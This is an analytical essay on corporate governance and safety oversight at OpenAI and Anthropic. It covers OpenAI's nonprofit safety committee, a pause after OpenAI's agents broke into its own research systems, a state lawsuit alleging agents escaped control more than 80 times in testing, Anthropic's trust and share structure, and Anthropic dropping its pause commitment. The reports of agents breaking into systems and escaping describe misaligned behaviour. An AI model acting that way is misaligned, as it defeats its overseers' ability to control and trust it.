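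On August 18 a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the critical threshold. The company released Astra within days, according to a TechCrunch report that Sizov (2026) published in Ukrainian.

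This restraint probably hurt OpenAI, since idle computing power is expensive and a rival could have used those weeks to catch up. OpenAI hasn't said what it lost. The wait was fairly short. Counting from the first announcement, the largest training run restarted after three weeks and the model came out after about a month.

The most direct explanation for the pause is OpenAI's safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards during development as well as at release for any model that reaches the critical threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior managers accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees their decisions. On paper, then, managers decided to pause. In its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was tightening safeguards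 because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

OpenAI has not attributed the pause to the committee. The committee may have asked for it privately, and managers may have acted because they knew the committee could block Astra's release. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to pause. Its agents had just broken into its own research systems, and even a company that cared only about profit would want to secure those systems before training a more capable hacker on them. Bad publicity and the prospect of state investigations were further reasons. A conventional company with the same framework might also have paused after the events of that summer.

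The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved Astra's. When the model came out, Kolter had not commented publicly on the safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of them.

### Rules written after the event

The same framework didn't specify safeguards for critical models, because OpenAI planned to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year. The April 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI designated Astra as critical, so staff had to work out the protections for the company's most dangerous model while they were building it. That version also predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

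OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. Not For Private Gain credits the company with recognising the problem but objects that it should have revised the framework before the incident. The company has a partial defence, since it is hard to specify safeguards for abilities that nobody has seen. Still, the purpose of writing rules in advance is to settle them before a valuable model is waiting for release, and by August OpenAI already had such a model.

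In May 2026 OpenAI had published another set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. According to Not For Private Gain, these newer rules are weaker. They apply mostly to models that outsiders use, they say only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, and they omit the promise to stop development when a model becomes critical. OpenAI's main restraint in August therefore came from the older rules, which do not carry those fines. The fines would be small for OpenAI anyway, since investors had valued it at $852 billion in March.

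In *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that in September Altman called for global standards and argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. The speech is evidence of what management was willing to promise, but it doesn't show what the Foundation would have required without the speech.

### Staff, independence and disclosure

In a September report, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee could do its job even if it wanted to. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, to give away money and run its general operations, and six months later it still had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures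 safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation could get more from the company. The California Attorney General's agreement requires the company to provide reasonable staff, technology and research access for free, and if the company and the Foundation disagree about what the mission requires, the Foundation's board decides. A board that wanted fifty engineers to inspect the company's testing could make a strong case for them. But in early September, nine of the Foundation's ten board members also sat on the company's board, which would have had to meet that demand.

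The coalition also questions the directors' independence because it counts six of those ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, adds that, about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares.

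These ties make it harder to trust decisions that directors make in private. They don't prove that any director has put profit ahead of safety, and a bank's chief executive may have more to lose from AI-driven hacking than from a delayed model. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's own board decide which outside interests would compromise a director's independence.

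Much of the coalition's report is about disclosure, because outsiders can't tell what the committee has done. OpenAI has not said which decisions count as "safety and security", whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, or when managers told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The agreements require OpenAI to report annually on progress towards its mission, and the coalition wanted it to answer these questions in the first report.

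That report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The agreement requires a report only "at least annually", so one somewhat later in the year might still satisfy it.

### A second outsider on the board

OpenAI has no known reply to the coalition's report, but some of its later actions bear on the complaints. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, and he also advises the US government. In its announcement, the Foundation argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance.

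The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware's summary simply requires two such directors. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair, which could mean that someone already on the board had to give up a seat at the company. No existing director needed to do that once Christiano joined. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI barely met the requirement and notes that nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

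Christiano's views make the appointment more than a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he went further in November, saying of AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

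Christiano, a committee member, has publicly called for developers to stop a kind of work that OpenAI relies on. The committee's authority to stop that work at OpenAI depends on how the company interprets "mitigation measures", and Christiano has only one vote. He asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For OpenAI, that would include publishing the committee's requests and what the company does in response.

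OpenAI has also let more outsiders see its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these groups report directly to the committee as well as to managers, they could give the committee some of the independent information it seems to have lacked in June. They can't stop a release or a training run themselves.

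### California goes to court

The same day, California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

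Under the agreements, the attorney general was to get regular meetings with senior staff and timely information about the company's operations. Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a year of meetings had not given the state the information it needed to understand the incidents.

The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state could also use against a developer with an ordinary board. An injunction might force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but that restraint would come from a court enforcing general law, and the Foundation would be one of the parties resisting it. OpenAI faces other government pressure that does not depend on its structure. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, describes an investigation into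 user safety, data practices and child protection that was already under way in June.

### Selling shares and keeping promises

The filing in that title was OpenAI's preliminary paperwork for selling shares to the public, which AP (2026) reported on June 9. In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's special shares, but new shares would dilute its ordinary stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, instead of 90%. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights will both survive the offering.

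Public investors would also have reason to ask about the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first.

The agreements require the company to publish the charter as a statement of the principles it will follow. The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it could always find that the rival's values or safety fell short. The coalition reports that Altman said in August he expected OpenAI to have an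 internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival may also soon be close enough for the promise to apply, but OpenAI has said little about how it would carry it out.

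## How much power does Anthropic's trust have?

Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company it controls, whereas the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are separate from the company's board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect four of its seven directors. How much that power matters depends on what the founders, staff and shareholders can do when they disagree with the trustees. Outsiders had to guess at many of the rules for such disagreements until October 2026, when Anthropic published the trust agreement in its filing to sell shares to the public.

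### A majority that took three years

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it gave the trust a special class of stock, Class T, that carried the right to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the plan as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. It phased in their power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

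Anthropic's trust serves the company's own purpose, whereas most trusts serve particular people. The trustees must therefore make sure the company balances its stockholders' returns with its public mission and the interests of those it affects. A conscientious trustee would have to give some weight to a $300 million contract that the company would lose by testing for three more months. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore stockholders' interests when they decide about safety.

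Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and they have since chosen their own successors. Two of the five soon left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job. The next new trustee did not join until 2025. The trust was also slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors to Anthropic's board. Its first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024.

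Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's charter entitled the trust to four of seven seats. On April 14, about a year before the deadline, the trust filled the fourth seat with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

The trust's majority lasted until May, when Kreps resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter, found that the trust had not replaced Kreps by October 7. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a majority but would have lost any vote that divided the board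 along those lines. The vacancy may reflect the difficulty of finding good directors, but Anthropic was also preparing a new charter during those months.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. The public offering raised about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

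The new charter separates votes from financial stakes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
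| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

The public bought Class A shares. In its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Even if they all voted for the same candidate, the founders could outvote them with their single Class F share.

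A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Suppose three founders want one candidate for the board, three want another and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for the first candidate, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, so the public in effect decides the election.

Unlike at most technology companies, the founders' control also doesn't depend on how much stock they keep. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The Class F share disappears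 only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

Employees get Class E shares, which give them votes but no money. Reuters reported in September that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, Business Standard, 2026).

The Class N shares removed one threat to the trust. Critics used to worry that Amazon and Google could gather enough votes to abolish it. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, which exclude the underwriters' extra shares. Their Class N stock has no vote on general matters, but it converts to Class A if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

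Google and the chip suppliers can still apply pressure through their contracts. In October Rijo reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's share purchase used up part of what it had promised, and Zinner puts the remaining financing at $10 billion. If a three-month delay made Anthropic miss a target attached to that money, Google might withhold the money without needing a vote. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way.

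Anthropic could probably afford the delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand before the offering. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months from the end of September are about $71 billion, or about $18 billion a quarter. The offering therefore gave the trust an advantage that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, because Anthropic has enough money to withstand a dispute with its funders for a while. But its longer-term commitments are around $900 billion, so it will eventually need either rapid growth or more outside money.

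### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, its safety team wants three more months of testing, and the board approves the release anyway. The trustees think this is reckless, but the founders disagree.

The trustees can't order the company to wait. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the directors, and they can remove and replace the ones they elected. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats.

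However, a board committee can refer the trust's choice for one of the four seats to the employees, who vote on it with their Class E shares. The trust can put new people in the other three seats even if the founders disagree.

That gives the board three new directors who favour waiting and three directors elected by the founders' votes, who favour release. If the employees accept the trust's candidate for the last seat, the new majority can hold back the model and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei. If they reject the candidate and the seat stays empty, the board divides three to three. The charter that applied in early October would have let Amodei break the tie. It is unclear whether the new charter keeps that rule, but even without it, a deadlocked board couldn't overturn a release it had already approved.

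The employees would therefore settle the dispute if the committee chose to ask them. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and founded the company with her brother Dario and others, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. If that committee handles the referral, as seems likely, a founder will help decide whether the trust's choice goes to a staff vote. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of its board seats, so the trust's own power allows management to take part in the process that checks the trust.

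Delay would also help the founders. The trustees would have to find up to four qualified people willing to join a board during a public fight, and they went more than four months without replacing Kreps. Customers could be using the model before the new directors met.

The trust's influence is probably greatest before anyone votes. A director who knows that the trustees care about testing, and who wants to keep the seat, may ask for the three months without being threatened. The trustees can have this influence only if they know what is happening. Morley and colleagues describe terms that let the trustees request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. The charter in force in early October also required advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. On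 paper, the trustees are much better placed to stay informed than the OpenAI directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### A vote on some risk reports

The trust does have a direct say in one kind of decision about models. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to write risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report is adequate and whether the resulting plans for a model can go ahead. But as Sharma explains, they need explicit approval from both the board and the trust when their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses.

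Frontier developers are most tempted to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, so it makes sense to require approval of that excuse from people with no financial stake. Suppose tests show that the finished model could help an attacker break into hospital networks. Managers can approve the report themselves if they argue that their safeguards will prevent this. But if they admit that the safeguards are imperfect and argue that a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, the trustees can refuse approval without replacing any directors.

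The managers who write the report have a reason to emphasise the safeguards and play down the comparison with rivals, and somebody has to judge when a case relies "heavily" on that comparison. Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. The requirement also comes from a company policy, which is generally easier to revise than a charter.

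*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's edition of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop the company's decisions. This is accurate for the risk reports that need the trust's approval, but on most other decisions the trustees have to work through directors.

### Who can make the trustees act?

The trustees might also fail to use their powers. They might trust the founders too much, or be too busy with their main jobs to notice a dangerous plan.

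Very few people could take the trustees to court. Shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes, have held that stake for a year and keep it until the case ends. Sharma notes that the pool excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. At the offer price, a tenth of the Class A shares would cost very roughly $90 billion, about what the public paid for all the shares it bought in November. By comparison, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue a listed public benefit corporation's directors over their duty to balance interests.

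The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each enforce the agreement as well. A trustee who thought the others were neglecting safety could therefore go to court alone, which may be the most useful of these rights for the public. If the trustees replaced directors to delay the model, the founders could use their company's right to challenge them. They might argue that the trustees had ignored the stockholders' interests, which the trust's purpose requires them to consider. People outside the company whom a release might endanger are not listed among those who can enforce the agreement.

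### Can anyone abolish the trust?

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that the trust would turn out badly. In 2023, the trustees could change the trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the trust grew more powerful. It didn't publish the required percentage, which was 85% according to one later account.

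The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. According to loops, converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Any means of bypassing the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic filed that agreement in October. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So it still seems possible to override the trust, but different people now hold that power. It is unclear whether the 85% threshold still applies and, if so, which shares count towards it.

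Outside investors almost certainly can't use an 85% rule on their own. If the Class F share counts, outside investors can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. If only Class A shares count, the founders own about a seventh of them by a rough estimate, so with very little help from staff they could reach the 15% or so needed to block the change. After the offering, the founders look much more dangerous to the trust than Wall Street does, although the headline of Gioino's Fortune article earlier in 2026 described Anthropic's safety mission as one that "Wall Street can veto".

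Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's with Reiter, thinks an exit of this kind makes mission guardians workable. He told Fortune (2026) that the ice cream company's directors "could do whatever they wanted" and "couldn't easily be removed", and called the arrangement ill-considered. Investors should be more willing to fund a company with a mission guardian if they know they can remove a disastrous one. A guardian that can be removed also has a reason to consult people and choose carefully which decisions to oppose, which the OpenAI directors failed to do in 2023.

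Critics of the trust reply that trustees who can lose their powers for using them will avoid using them. The trustees were supposed to act when the people who run Anthropic or profit from it want something dangerous, and those same people would vote on the override. Before October, critics also complained that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing the threshold and who held the votes. An 85% threshold protects the trustees well if a large and varied group of shareholders holds the votes, but would protect them little if three allied investors held 90%.

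Fried's argument is strongest when investors hold the override, because they put up the money and the agreement should let them leave a relationship that has gone badly wrong. It applies less easily to founders and employees, since the founders are the managers the trust is meant to supervise. Each founder had about $20 billion of stock when the shares went on sale, while the trustees have none.

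The 2023 dispute at OpenAI suggests how the override might work in practice. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board. If Anthropic's staff backed Amodei in the same way, the founders could overrule the trust lawfully, without anyone having to threaten to leave for Microsoft. The trust would be in a much stronger position if a large part of the staff believed the model was unsafe. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and a staff vote would give them a formal way to act on that. But many also own stock, and a long delay could lower its price.

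If someone obtained the Class T share without being bound to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, as KSL reports. Those provisions leave directors much freedom, so they would not be a substitute for the trust.

### Good governance or AI safety?

Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this.

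In 2023 the five trustees included Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Matheny, whose organisation studies national security. The other three, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, ran organisations connected with global health, poverty or charitable giving. By October 2026 only Shah, the chair, remained of these five. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee in October.

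None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety, although the cover of Anthropic's prospectus still lists it first among their areas of expertise. Christiano, the only original trustee known mainly for that research, now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The directors the trust elected have run a drug company, a film-streaming service and parts of the White House. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

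Anthropic has presented the newer trustees as experts on AI's effects on the world. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic cited the growing connection between AI and geopolitics. In its July announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) emphasised his experience of economies in crisis. The trust also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which covers democracy and prosperity as well as technical safety problems.

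There is a case for trustees like these. Their job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be better at that than researchers. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under great pressure, and none of the four needs Anthropic's approval to have a successful career. They can also ask specialists to explain test results.

But in 2023 Anthropic said the trust might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders evaluate future models for catastrophic risks and protect those models from hostile states. Trustees who approve risk reports also have to judge whether the technical arguments in them are sound. If the only specialists available work for the company, the trustees will have trouble knowing when to doubt what they are told. They could address much of this criticism by giving the vacant seat to an independent safety researcher.

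Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public offering to put the structure under increasing pressure. The founders' votes should protect it from most shareholder pressure while the Class F share exists. Once that share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect the three remaining directors. The board will then become staggered, so activist investors will need several years to win even those seats.

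Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. No founder will be able to outvote the trustees' opponents or rally the staff against the trustees, and the company may also have lost much of its original technical judgement. Today's four trustees, or their successors, will have picked the trustees who then choose most of the board.

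## What has Anthropic given up for safety, and did its structure cause it?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which its trustees removed a director over safety or stopped a model from going on sale. Evidence that the structure works must therefore come from signs that it influenced decisions in which the company gave something up. Since 2022, Anthropic has held back two models and refused the terms of a very powerful customer. It has also withdrawn a promise to hold back future models.

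### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, at least six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but kept it for safety research and did not release Claude until March 2023. In a 2023 essay on AI safety, the company explained that it did not want to speed up the industry, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

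In hindsight, the delay seems to have lost Anthropic a great deal, because ChatGPT became the chatbot that most people knew, though a chatbot from a small, unknown company might have failed. But even OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT, so Anthropic's founders probably didn't think they were giving up the consumer market. The loss a company expected is better evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety than the loss that followed.

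Anthropic's structure had almost nothing to do with the decision to hold Claude back. The trust did not elect a director until 2024. The company was already a public benefit corporation, but the business judgment rule would have protected an ordinary board that made the same choice. Much of its money had come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a large donor to similar causes, so its investors had less reason than most to rush a release. The founders wanted to wait, and nobody with power over them is known to have objected. They stopped waiting once ChatGPT had started a race that keeping Claude off the market could no longer prevent.

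### A model for defenders first

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, the only known release decision in which they may have played a part.

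Anthropic must have lost some sales, but perhaps not many. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company short of chips loses less by withholding an expensive model, because it can earn money by running a cheaper one on the same chips. The selected organisations' work was also good advertising.

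The public may have gained a good deal from such work. In the foreword to the company's Public Benefit Report, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders have found with Claude. (The figure isn't limited to Mythos.)

Encouragement from trustees is weak evidence that they caused the decision, because managers may already have planned a limited release. To credit the trustees, we would need to know that managers had planned a wider release and changed their minds after hearing from the trust. Managers also had their own reasons to limit the release, since a wave of attacks using Claude would have damaged the company and invited the government to intervene.

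In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were off the market for almost three weeks, until Anthropic restored them on July 1. Anthropic did not choose this withdrawal, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls a "White House shutdown".

### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Department of War (the Defense Department) wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

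Anthropic has said the designation could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

These warnings probably overstate the loss so far. A company suing the government has reason to emphasise the harm, and a prospectus normally lists anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the designation clearly did not cripple the business. Still, the company took a large risk, because in February it couldn't know how many customers would follow the government's lead.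 It has kept to its position under continued government pressure.

The refusal is only partly about safety in the sense of preventing accidents. An unreliable model in an autonomous weapon could kill people before anyone noticed the mistake, but mass surveillance could do harm even if the model worked perfectly. In both cases Anthropic gave weight to people other than its customers and shareholders, as its public purpose calls for.

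The structure's role in the refusal is harder to establish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the refusal in public, and there is no sign that the trustees had to insist on it. Public benefit status let the directors give their real reasons, but a conventional board could also have refused by arguing that a scandal would drive away customers and staff. The pressure came from the government, and a trust that elects directors offers no protection against that. To credit the structure, we would need evidence that investors demanded a settlement and that they could have forced one at an ordinary company.

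This decision has so far held up under pressure better than Anthropic's other decisions to hold back. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors still bought the company's shares when it went public with the dispute unresolved.

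### Withdrawing the promise to pause

Anthropic gave up the best-known commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the replacement and a history of earlier changes.

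| Version | What Anthropic promised |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures |
| October 2024 | To keep its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| February 2026 | To promote stricter standards for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally |

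The new version still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

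This leaves out the case in which a less careful rival is close behind. Suppose the finished model is highly capable and the safety team needs three more months to make it safe. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to wait even if a careless rival was a month from releasing its own model, but it makes no such promise under the new one. If the rival were two months behind, Anthropic might have to start waiting, but it could stop once the rival had nearly caught up. The promise now applies mainly when Anthropic would lose little ground by waiting.

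### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it often cannot tell from its tests whether a model has become dangerous. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests, while laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time the trials finish. Second, the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place on its own, since the research organisation RAND had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

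In the policy itself, Anthropic also made a version of the frontier argument, reasoning that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

The difficulty of meeting the strictest safeguards is a serious reason for changing the policy. If the standard was impossible to meet, a promise to pause until Anthropic met it could have become a promise to stop building frontier models. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly rather than defining the standard so loosely that it was easy to meet. But its own warnings about AI give outsiders reason to ask whether stopping would have been so unreasonable.

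Competition is a weaker excuse, because the promise was supposed to bind the company when competition pressed it not to wait. One board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the Greek story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A company that expects strong commercial pressure later has the same reason to bind itself early.

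Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so the old promise is not known to have forced a pause. Anthropic does say that it developed better filters against biological and chemical weapons to comply with it, and put the stricter safeguards into force in May 2025 at "reasonable costs". This is the best evidence that the framework changed how the company behaved, but it concerns a written rule and gives no direct evidence about the trust.

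Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it probably broke no formal rule. But people who trusted the company or worked there partly because of those commitments lost that reason to do so.

### Who approved the change

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure in February, the directors approved ending the pause commitment and the trustees gave their views. Anthropic's announcement does not report how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

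The trustees had no veto over the change. They had not yet filled the fourth board seat, which would have given their directors a majority, but the directors they had already elected could have objected. The change went ahead, so the trustees and their directors either agreed with the founders, failed to persuade them or chose not to oppose them.

The new policy also gave the trust its vote on risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. That vote applies to many of the situations that the old promise covered. Anthropic replaced a rule that required it to stop with a decision by the trustees, who can tell it to stop, so their judgement now matters more.

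The replacement may not last either. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by May 26, 2026. Even if those revisions were minor, a company that can change its own rules this easily can also change the rule that gives the trust a vote.

### The computing bill

Directors and trustees can refuse to release a model, but Anthropic still has to pay for the chips and data centres it has ordered. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

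Some of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand for Claude, while customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. Missing one obligation could also put Anthropic in default on others. It might then have to repay debts early, or it might lose access to computing power.

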